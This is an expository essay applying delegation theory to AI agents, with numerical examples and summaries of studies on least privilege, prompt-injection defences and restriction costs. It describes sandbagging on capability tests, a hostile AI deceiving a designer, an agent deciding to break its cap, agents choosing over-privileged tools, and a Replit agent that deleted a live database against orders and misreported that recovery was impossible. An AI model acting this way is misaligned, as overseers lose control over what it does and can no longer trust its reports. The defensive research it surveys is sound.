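Under a cap $c$, the agent spends $\theta + b$ if that is permitted and $c$ if it isn't. The principal's expected loss is therefore

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{(1-c)^3+b^3}{3}.$$

The term $b^2(c-b)$ comes from cheap repairs, where the agent overspends by exactly $b$. The rest comes from repairs where the cap stops it. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at a rate of $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c = 1-b$. For any bias up to 1/2, this is the best cap, and the loss is

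$$L(1-b) = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

If the agent wants to spend $350 more than the right amount, the best cap is $650. This cap limits the agent whenever the right amount is above $300. The right amounts in those cases average $650, so the cap is the best single amount for all the repairs it affects. If the agent wants to overspend by $500 or more, the best cap is $500, and the agent always spends all of it. The company would choose the same amount without the agent's help, so it gains nothing by delegating.

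| | Principal, $b = 0.35$ | Agent, $b = 0.35$ | Principal, $b = 0.1$ | Agent, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company always spends $500 | 0.083 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Agent decides without a cap | 0.123 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Agent decides under the best cap | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

At a bias of 0.35, the company would rather spend $500 on every repair than give the agent full discretion. The cap makes delegation worthwhile, so both sides gain, as in the deployment game. The company's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.065 and the agent's from 0.206 to 0.114. At a bias of 0.1, the company would delegate even without a cap, so the cap helps only the company and raises the agent's loss from 0 to 0.003. The dividing line is a bias of $\sqrt{1/12}$, or about 0.29, where full discretion and a fixed $500 are equally bad for the company. Between that bias and 0.5, the best cap helps both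 sides.

The company must also commit to allowing any spending below the cap, as well as to enforcing the cap itself. When the agent asks for $500, the company can work out that the right amount is $150, and it will be tempted to approve only that. But an agent that expected this would ask for a different amount, and the company could no longer learn anything from its choices.

### When a cap is the wrong shape

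A cap works well here because the agent's bias is the same for every repair. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find the best set of actions to permit for a much wider variety of preferences. They show that permitting a single unbroken range of actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. They apply the theory to legislative rules and to regulating a monopolist that knows its costs better than the regulator does.

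Permitting a range of amounts can be a poor choice if the agent responds too little to circumstances. Suppose a timid agent starts from $500 and moves only a fifth of the way towards the right amount, so it spends $580 when it should spend $900. Its average bias is zero, but the company's loss is 0.053 if the agent has full discretion. If the company permits only $250 and $750, the agent picks whichever is closer to what it wants. It spends $750 whenever the right amount is above $500, and the loss falls to 0.021 because the agent can't choose a moderate amount and has to act on what it knows.

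Courts limit jurors in a similar way. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) gives the example of jurors who can't agree whether a defendant committed murder and are tempted to compromise on a lesser charge. The judge rules out this compromise by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

Gaps between the permitted options can also counteract a constant bias when only a few situations are possible. If every repair should cost either nothing or $1,000, the company can permit just those two amounts. An agent with a bias of 0.35 would like to spend $350 on a machine that needs no repair, but it spends nothing because $350 is closer to $0 than to $1,000. It also chooses correctly when the machine does need repair. Software permissions often have this form, since an agent can either merge a change or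 leave it alone.

Anesi and Seidmann also find that both sides can be better off if the agent knows less. In the earlier example, where repairs can cost up to $1,000 and the bias is 0.35, suppose the agent can see only whether the right amount is above or below $500, and the company permits only $350 and $850. If the right amount is below $500, the agent expects it to be $250 and wants to spend $600. Both permitted amounts are equally far from $600, so assume the agent picks $350. (It would prefer $350 if the company raised the upper amount to $860.) If the right amount is above $500, the agent picks $850. The company's loss is 0.031, compared with 0.065 when the agent is fully informed and under the best cap. The agent's loss also falls, from 0.114 to 0.083.

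The same two amounts would not work with a fully informed agent, which would choose $850 whenever the right amount was above $250. The company would then lose 0.087, more than if it hadn't delegated. The less informed agent can't pick out the cases in which overspending suits it best. A developer could therefore sometimes do better by withholding information than by tightening a cap. But this works only if the agent can't get the information some other way, which is doubtful for an AI that can search the company's files.

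### One cap for an unknown bias

So far we have assumed that the company knows the agent's bias, which is seldom realistic for an AI. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the principal knows only the probability of each possible bias. Suppose that training is equally likely to have produced an agent with a bias of 0.1 or one with a bias of 0.4. If the company knew the agent's bias, it would set the cap at $900 for a bias of 0.1 and $600 for a bias of 0.4.

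Asking the agent doesn't help. Both kinds want to spend too much, so both would claim to have the smaller bias and take the $900 cap. A menu of different caps fails for the same reason. Bergemann and colleagues prove that one cap for everyone does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets, as long as no possible bias is larger than that cap. The best common cap is

$$c^* = 1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]} = 1 - \sqrt{\bar{b}^2 + \sigma^2},$$

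where $\bar{b}$ is the average bias and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. In the example, the average squared bias is $(0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085$, so the cap is 0.71, or $710. For an agent with a known bias of 0.25, which is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, it would be 0.75. The uncertainty lowers the cap because a large bias does disproportionate damage.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias can also change whether the company would delegate without a cap. With an unrestricted agent whose bias is known to be 0.25, the company's loss is 0.063, which is better than the 0.083 from spending $500 every time. When the bias is uncertain, the average loss is 0.085, so the company would refuse to delegate. Under the common cap, the expected loss is 0.047, and the company accepts. Both kinds of agent prefer this to no delegation, although the less biased one loses 0.020 instead of the 0.003 it would lose if it could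 prove its bias.

*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a 2018 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reaches a similar conclusion for loss functions other than squared loss. If the principal dislikes large errors sufficiently more than small ones, it should offer every agent the same cap, whatever the distribution of biases.

A company might not be able to put probabilities on the bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) assumes that the principal knows only that the agent wants too much and how large the bias could be. The principal also doesn't know which values of $\theta$ are likely, and it wants to keep its worst possible expected loss low. It should then choose the permitted set at random, in a way that would suit the largest possible bias. This can be much more cautious than setting a cap based on probabilities. If there were a 99% chance that the bias was 0.1 and a 1%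 chance that it was 0.4, the common cap would be 0.89, hardly tighter than for a known bias of 0.1, but a principal guarding against the worst case would plan as if the bias were 0.4.

With a cap in place, a developer may prefer a less predictable training method. Suppose one method always produces a bias of 0.4, while another is equally likely to produce 0.3 or 0.5. Without a cap, the predictable method is better, with a loss of 0.160 against 0.170. With the best cap for each, the unpredictable method is slightly better, with a loss of 0.073 against 0.075, because the cap limits the damage if the bias is 0.5 and the company still benefits if it is 0.3. When the average bias is small, the predictable method is better even with a cap. For an average of 0.25, a known bias gives a loss of 0.042, against 0.047 for an even chance of 0.1 or 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues also find that knowing more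 about the bias becomes more valuable as the average bias falls, because better-aligned agents get more discretion and there is more to lose.

### Capability that an AI can hide but not fake

AI developers ask a model what it wants and also test what it can do. A model can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. They cite experiments in which language models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a model wouldn't need to understand its situation to do this, since repeated rounds of training and testing could favour models that happen to score low.

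Suppose the repair agent's capability is the largest repair it can carry out, and the company sets the cap based on a test of that capability. If a low score earned a higher cap than a high score, a capable agent would deliberately score low. The cap therefore can't fall as the score rises.

| | Weaker agent (repairs up to $800) | Stronger agent (any repair) | Does testing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
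| Bias falls with capability | Bias 0.4, best cap $600 | Bias 0.1, best cap $900 | Yes |
| Bias rises with capability | Bias 0.1, best cap $800 | Bias 0.4, best cap $600 | No |

If the stronger agent is the less biased one, it passes the test to get its $900 cap. The weaker agent would like that cap too but can't pass. The company does as well as if it had known which agent it had, and its expected loss is 0.042 instead of the 0.047 from a common cap. If the stronger agent is the more biased one, it fails the test on purpose to get the $800 cap meant for the weaker agent. The company then can do no better than a common cap of $710, so the test doesn't help.

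Bias might also be largest in agents of middling capability. In that case, the best schedule sets one cap for those agents and a looser one for agents that prove they are highly capable, because only well-aligned agents can pass the hardest tests.

Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. This makes sense when test scores reflect what a model can do. But if a high score leaves a model with fewer permissions than a low one would, and the model's objective favours having more, the policy rewards sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low. The developers could reduce the problem with tests that a model can't easily recognise or with methods that bring out hidden abilities. Otherwise they may have to restrict apparently weak models almost as tightly as strong ones.

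### Letting a weaker AI set the limits

A monitor that can read an agent's reasoning may be able to detect the agent's bias even if it can't do the agent's job. The company could then let the monitor decide how much freedom the agent gets, but the monitor may be biased too. Suppose the monitor is biased toward spending $100 too much on every repair, while the agent is either unbiased or biased toward spending $300 too much. Under the formulas that Bergemann and colleagues derive, the company's losses depend on how much authority it gives the monitor.

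| What the monitor can do | Agent is unbiased | Agent wants $300 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose $500 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose the agent's permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can only approve or reject the agent can do little harm to an unbiased one, but it also approves the biased one, even though the company would do slightly better with $500. If the monitor can choose the permitted actions, it caps the biased agent's spending, but it also makes the unbiased agent spend at least $200 on everything, because that suits the monitor. If it can set rewards, it makes either agent overspend by exactly $100.

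With these numbers, the company should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%. If the chance is between 9% and 12%, the company should let the monitor set permissions, and if it is above 12%, rewards. The more the company distrusts the agent relative to the monitor, the more authority the monitor should have.

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward schedules that makes a biased monitor report the agent's bias honestly. If the monitor misreports, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action, which harms the monitor more than misreporting could benefit it. This works perfectly in the model because the monitor always knows the agent's bias. A real monitor could trigger the same extreme action by making an honest mistake, so the method would be risky in practice.

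### An agent that may be hostile

All these agents want roughly what the company wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that either shares the designer's goal or wants the opposite. The designer can't tell which, and decides how much information to give the AI.

In their example, the designer knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without an AI, the designer's best option is to treat nobody. An AI could help by telling the designer how a patient attribute, such as a heartbeat pattern, relates to needing treatment. The designer can check how common the attribute is and whether the AI's claims are consistent with the overall rate of 40%, but not whether the claims are true.

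Suppose 40% of patients have the attribute, and they are exactly the ones who need treatment. If a friendly AI reports this, the designer treats them and gains 0.40 per patient in the population. A hostile AI reports that none of them needs treatment but that two-thirds of the other patients do. The total needing treatment is still 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the other 60%, none of whom needs it, and loses 0.60 per patient in the population.

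The designer can reduce the damage by choosing a rarer attribute. Suppose only 19% of patients have it. The designer would treat the other 81% only if the AI claimed that at least half of them needed treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which the designer would know was false. The AI can therefore mislead the designer only about the 19%.

| What the AI may use | Best case with a friendly AI | Worst case with a hostile AI |
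|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute of 19% of patients | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients | 0.40 | −0.60 |

If the designer weighs these cases by the chance that the AI is friendly, the best of the three options is the common attribute when that chance is above about 66%, the rare attribute when it is between 50% and about 66%, and neither attribute when it is below 50%. Fudenberg and Liang find that as a designer becomes more worried about the worst case, the designer should rely on the AI for fewer groups of patients, first dropping groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment and last dropping those closest to an even split.

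The rare attribute caps how many patients the AI can affect. That makes it useful whatever the AI's objective, since even a hostile AI can do no more harm than mistreating the 19%. It wouldn't protect the designer from an AI that could do something other than make claims about patients, such as change the records used to check those claims.

### How much alignment is enough

People often delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own. A client may hire a financial adviser whose fees are higher than they would like, because the adviser knows more about investing. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI's advantages outweigh its misalignment. They consider how accurate its beliefs are, how well its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the actions available to it.

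There is a proof that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned, meaning that the principal would agree with the agent's preferences between actions after learning what the agent believes and values. Otherwise, there is some decision that the principal would rather make alone. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment, because the disagreement between them may never affect decisions of that kind.

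In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She expects to gain 2, so she opens it. Bob can learn one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, she would average 2.33 by letting him decide, because he would sometimes know to leave the box closed. But Bob is equally likely to value every opened box at 4 more than she does or at 3 less. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it open. Alice then averages 1.92 by letting him decide, so she should decide for herself, since the harm from Bob's misalignment slightly outweighs the benefit of his information.

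Delegating can be worthwhile when the agent has options that the person delegating lacks. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed and averages 0.67 per box across the three. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two more boxes, with averages of 2.5 and 5. He would earn her an average of 1.90 per box across all five, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged her 1 per box.

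Giving an agent more actions can also do harm. Suppose Alice loses 20 whenever a sixth box is opened, and Bob likes to open it for reasons of his own. Her average falls to −1.75. If she can't restrict Bob, she should turn him down, and she loses the good boxes as well. If she can lock the sixth box, her average returns to 1.90. A misaligned agent with a large action space can therefore be worth using if the principal can find and remove the few actions where the misalignment matters, though with a real AI, finding them is often the hardest part.

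### Limits that reward users for exaggerating

The user may also respond to a limit by lying to the agent. Suppose a shopping agent may bid at most 40% of what its user says an item is worth, and the best bid is half the true value. If the user values a painting at $200 and says so, the agent bids $80. If the user claims that it is worth $250, the agent bids $100, which is what the user wants. The limit therefore gives the user a reason to lie and doesn't prevent the higher bid.

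As Dube shows in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), this is a general problem. At most two of the following can be true of a limit at the same time:

- It is *binding*: a user who is honest doesn't get the best action that the agent could otherwise have taken.
- It is *truthful*: no user can do better by misdescribing what they want.
- It is *capability-preserving*: the best action is still available in response to some request.

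The proof is that if an honest description doesn't get a user the best action but another description would, the user gains by giving the other one. The only ways to remove this incentive are to make the best action unavailable or to let honest users have it.

Dube tested this on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, against one rival whose bid was equally likely to be anything up to $300. The best bid is again half the item's value. Without telling the model, Dube reduced any part of its bid above $40 by 60%. For an item worth $200, a model that bid the ideal $100 ended up with

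$$40 + 0.4 \times (100 - 40) = 64.$$

If the client claimed that the item was worth $380, the model would bid $190, which the limit would reduce to exactly $100. The client's expected profit would rise from $29.0 to $33.3. Clients of all 25 models could gain by exaggerating the item's value, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Exaggerating also helped under different auction rules, where honesty would have been best without the limit.

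A hard cap of $40 removed the reason to lie, because no description could produce a higher bid. But it lowered the client's expected profit by $16.2 on average. In another version, Dube gave five of the models a list of permitted bids that included the best one. Four chose it when the client was honest, so there was nothing to gain from lying, but GPT-4o chose a bid that was too high. Explaining the formula for the reduced bids worked less well. Two models adjusted almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and did worse than before.

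A developer should therefore prefer letting an agent choose the best permitted action to altering its choice afterwards. If a filter blocks an answer to one request but would allow the same answer to another, users have a reason to keep rephrasing. Dube suggests that this is partly why people "jailbreak" language models, or find requests that get past their safety training. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because Dube imposed the limit and the models' safety training played no part. A developer may also want to make the best answer unavailable when the user is trying to do harm.

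Even a limit that leaves each user's best action available can hurt everyone. In another of Dube's examples, two agents get 4 each if they cooperate on a difficult project and 3 each if both take an easy one. An agent that tries the difficult project alone gets 0. Removing the difficult project rules out the outcome in which both get 4, even though the removal seems harmless if each agent expects the other to take the easy one.

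### Agents that can break the cap

Delegation theory mostly assumes that the principal knows whether the agent wants to spend too much or too little. A cap does nothing about an agent that wants to spend too little. The theory also places all actions on a single scale, but there is no clear way to rank sending an email against running a program. The losses it considers are modest. An unrestricted agent with a bias of 0.35 overspends by $350 on each repair, but it never causes a catastrophe such as a factory fire. Bergemann and colleagues add that their model covers a single decision, while real principals change an agent's permissions as they learn from its behaviour. Their model also leaves out the possibility that an AI is unsure whether it is facing a test or a real task.

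The most important omission is that the agent always obeys the cap. Suppose instead that the $650 cap fails with probability $q$, and that the agent then spends whatever it likes. The company's expected loss is

$$0.065(1-q) + 0.123q,$$

which stays below 0.083 as long as $q$ is less than about 31%. A somewhat unreliable cap is therefore still worth having, provided that an agent without one does nothing worse than overspend.

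The result is different if the agent decides whether to break the cap. Under a cap $c$ that sometimes binds, the agent's expected loss is $(1-c+b)^3/3$, which it could reduce to zero by getting around the cap. With a cap of $650, it would gain 0.114 by doing so. If the effort and the risk of getting caught are equivalent to a loss of 0.06, and the agent decides before it sees any repairs, it breaks the cap. The company then loses 0.123, more than if it had never delegated.

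Raising the cap to $790 would lower the agent's gain from breaking it to 0.059, just under the 0.06 the agent would lose by doing so. The company would then lose 0.071, slightly more than if the agent obeyed a $650 cap but much less than if it broke one. So the best cap for an agent that can break it may be looser than the one the standard formula gives. If the company doubled the agent's loss from breaking the cap to 0.12, for example through better monitoring, it could go back to $650.

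## What restriction has cost and gained in working AI agents

Delegation theory measures a restriction by one number, the principal's loss. For working agents, it helps to measure three things separately: how much harm the restriction prevents, how many tasks the agent still completes, and how much of the user's time the restriction takes up. An agent with no permissions does no harm but completes nothing. One that asks before every action may be both safe and capable, but it saves its user little time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that heavy-handed governance drives people to create agents outside their organisation's control, where its limits don't apply. There is far less evidence on users' time than on the other two measures.

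### Agents that use more power than a task needs

The principle of least privilege would matter less if agents always chose the narrowest tool that worked. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary permissions and three have more than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the personnel system, which runs checks and keeps a log, or write directly to the database and skip both.

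The agent has five turns. The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues count a choice as needlessly powerful if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose broad tools mostly after ordinary ones had failed. It chose one on its first attempt in only 5 scenarios, in 13 more after one ordinary tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed.

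Yang and colleagues think that failures leave an agent unsure whether the ordinary tools work at all. Switching to another tool is then a sensible way to finish the job, which is all the scenario asks for. These rates are not evidence that the models want power. An agent that valued broad permissions for their own sake would have as much reason to use them on its first turn as on its third, but GPT-5.2 used them on its first turn less than 1% of the time. The scenarios also couldn't reveal a wish for power if a model had one, because they give the agent nothing else to do with the extra permissions.

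The results show that agents use spare options. A principal might leave an administrator's tool available, assuming the agent won't need it because it has a narrower one. In these tests, a dropped connection was often enough to make the agent use the administrator's tool. The inequality for a lone agent implies that the spare tool can only help with the agent's own objective of finishing the task, but the principal bears the extra risk.

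Ordinary safety training didn't stop models from making needlessly powerful choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after they were trained to refuse harmful requests. The training cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of needlessly powerful choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

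### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An easier approach is to label the tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the agents to use the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure before moving to a more powerful one. The first call to each ordinary tool failed and the second succeeded, so an agent never needed a broad tool.

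The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent received | Used a broad tool too early | Used a broad tool at all | Completed the task | Completed it without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

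An agent used a broad tool "too early" if it hadn't yet tried every ordinary tool. The labels alone halved early use, but most of that improvement was only delay. The model tried the three ordinary tools, got three errors, and then used a broad one anyway. The instruction did more to prevent this, probably because it told the model to retry. The content of the labels mattered, since labels in the same format that gave only irrelevant information, the tool's typical response time, didn't reduce early use on any of the eight models.

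The same caution came with a larger drop in task completion for Llama-3.1-8B, which completed 82.0% of tasks without labels and 45.2% with them, mostly because it began calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a broad tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks even without labels. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Reporting problems is a good habit, and coding agents cheated less once they could hand back an impossible task, but here a second attempt would have worked.

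Removing the broad tools would have prevented every misuse in these scenarios. How many more tasks would have failed depends on what each model does when it runs out of tools to try. A model that retries would fail no additional tasks, but one that gives up would fail many that it now completes by misusing the broad tools. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a supplement to enforcement because a model can ignore a label.

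### Systems that enforce least privilege

Much of the work on enforcement concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. An agent that follows them may send the attacker its user's data. Enforcement makes the harmful action unavailable, whether or not the agent recognises the trick.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every action an agent attempts against rules about which tools it may use and with what inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox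 to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the system blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post its summary.

A hidden instruction might mislead the language model that writes the rules, so Progent uses a conventional program to check whether each change adds permissions or only removes them. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions need approval from a person or from an automatic setting the user has chosen.

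CaMeL splits an agent into one model that plans and another that reads. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. The reading model processes emails and web pages but can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in an email or web page can therefore corrupt a summary but can't add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to each agent in small teams and measured its protection and drawbacks on five models.

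In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) use *causal gating* to hide risky tools until the agent needs them. Each tool comes with a description of what it requires and what it produces, so a planner can work out which tool is the next step towards the goal. A risky tool appears only if it is that next step and a trusted source has authorised it. An agent summarising an email, for example, never sees the tool for deleting one. They tested the method on a simulated worst-case agent, which obeys any hidden instruction as long as the tool for it is available.

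| System | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, on the AgentDojo benchmark | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, on the ASB benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate benchmark |
| Causal gating, worst-case agent | 100% | 0% | 100% with and without it |

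All three systems prevented nearly every attack in their own tests, and the drawbacks of restriction varied far more than the protection. The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different attacks and agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found similarly strong protection when it compared its own limits on what agents can delegate with Progent's rules. Both systems blocked every attack and completed similar shares of tasks under attack.

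CaMeL loses points because its planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before it receives any. Stronger models do this better, and the two strongest in the test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average instead of 21.6.

The perfect score for causal gating depends on how the planner weighs the length of each route to the goal against the risk of the tools on it. When Iyer and Suresh Babu gave risk too little weight, the planner chose short routes through risky tools that nobody had authorised yet. The gate withheld those tools, and the agent failed half of the tasks that needed authorisation. Attacks still never succeeded, so a test that measured only harm would have missed these failures. The tasks were also synthetic, and the researchers assigned the risk levels by hand. The protection disappears if an attacker can forge the authorisation, for example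 with email text that marks a recipient as confirmed.

### Working out what a task needs

All of this assumes somebody can say which permissions a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is harder for an agent than for an ordinary app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions once, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If a user asks it to comment on one issue in a software project, it needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it no longer needs permission to write on the page. By then it may have read text from an attacker, which could influence any new permissions it asks for. Restarting with a clean memory would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

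A task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. An agent that has to send a colleague the sales figures could read them from a shared folder and email them, or query a database and post them in a chat. Each set of permissions is minimal because removing any of them makes the task impossible, but neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds no standard rule for choosing between such sets. Rating scales often don't help. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which would lead to better decisions but give that person more to read.

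### Whether fewer tools make agents more accurate

A shorter list of tools makes some models better at their job, which partly offsets the drawbacks of restriction. *When Tools Get in the Way* found that giving six models a tool they didn't need cut the share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. Four of the models accounted for nearly all of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Without a weather tool, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but with one, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed.

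The gain also depends on which tools are removed. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) had two models investigate software faults with access to system logs, a team chat and a project planner. Removing the chat and the planner did not significantly change accuracy, but removing the logs noticeably lowered it.

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which tool will be useful, so the list has to be a guess. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a program to decide how many tools to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these lists, compared with 87.1% when the list always had five. In one collection of 370 tools, the program showed about 7 on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time, nearly as often as a fixed list of 50.

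The approach is weakest on unusual requests. In a collection of 3,251 tools, the program ranked the right tool sixth to twentieth for some requests. For those requests, a fixed list of five always missed the right tool, and the adaptive lists included it only 16.7% of the time. If the agent may use only the listed tools, it fails whenever the right one is missing, however capable it is. A developer can let the agent ask for a longer list to improve accuracy, but if the list is meant to provide security, the developer has to decide who may approve the request.

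### Approval requests and sandboxes

The best way to reduce the burden of approving an agent's actions is to request approval less often and for more important decisions. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules added permissions and therefore needed approval. At that rate, an agent whose rules changed 50 times a day would ask for approval about three times.

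Most of Progent's protection came from limits that required no human review. Its main results come from a setting that automatically accepted every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every later addition, the rate fell to 0%.

Sandboxes let agents ask for approval less often by making more actions safe enough to allow automatically. A coding agent without a sandbox has to ask before running almost any command, because a command might delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent can run commands freely within those limits and asks only when it needs to go outside them. Anthropic reported in October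 2025 that the sandbox had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

This is a small-scale version of the deployment game. A user who wouldn't let an unrestricted agent work alone for an hour might let a sandboxed one. The agent loses some actions but gains unsupervised time, so it can complete more work. The 84% figure measures only the burden, not how much harm the sandbox prevented or how often the agent failed because it couldn't reach something it needed.

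### The deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

Lemkin had only instructed the agent, which still had full access to live data during development work, though such work needs only a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation is about as good as a restriction gets on all three measures, because it prevents a serious loss, hardly affects what the agent can build, and doesn't require the user to answer any questions.

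Attackers can exploit excess permissions too. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real products and found that several, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Cursor, involved a failure of least privilege.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Most restrictions aren't as cheap as a separate database. Suppose one lowers the share of tasks an agent completes from 90% to 80%, and the share that end in serious harm from 1% to 0.1%. Let $V$ be the value of a completed task and $H$ the cost of a serious harm. The restriction is worth having if

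$$(0.01 - 0.001)\,H \;>\; (0.90 - 0.80)\,V, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad H > \frac{0.10}{0.009}\,V \approx 11.1\,V.$$

Restricting the agent is therefore worthwhile when a serious harm outweighs the benefit of about 11 completed tasks. If each task saves someone half an hour, that is about five and a half hours of work. Losing a company's customer records would do far more damage than losing those hours, while sending a draft to the wrong colleague would usually do less.

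The calculation should also include the user's time. If the restriction leads to approval requests that each use time worth 2% of a completed task's value, the left side has to cover 0.12 instead of 0.10, and the break-even point rises to about 13 tasks.

The original rate of harm matters much more. If the unrestricted agent caused serious harm in only 0.2% of tasks, the restriction would prevent one harm in a thousand tasks instead of nine, and would be worthwhile only if one harm were at least as bad as losing 100 completed tasks. Rates this low are hard to measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 949 attempts on some models, but that result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%.

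Their figures for CaMeL also show how the balance changes as models improve. If one task in a hundred contains an attack, and we treat the losses on one benchmark and the attacks on the other as if they concerned the same tasks, CaMeL reduces completed tasks by 0.216 per task attempted and prevents 0.00127 successful attacks, averaged over the five models. It is then worth using if a successful attack does more harm than losing about 170 completed tasks. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the break-even point is about 1,800 because, although they lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, they resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. This resistance isn't a good reason to leave them unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model do better than the fixed attacks in a benchmark, and a strong agent often has access to more that is worth stealing.

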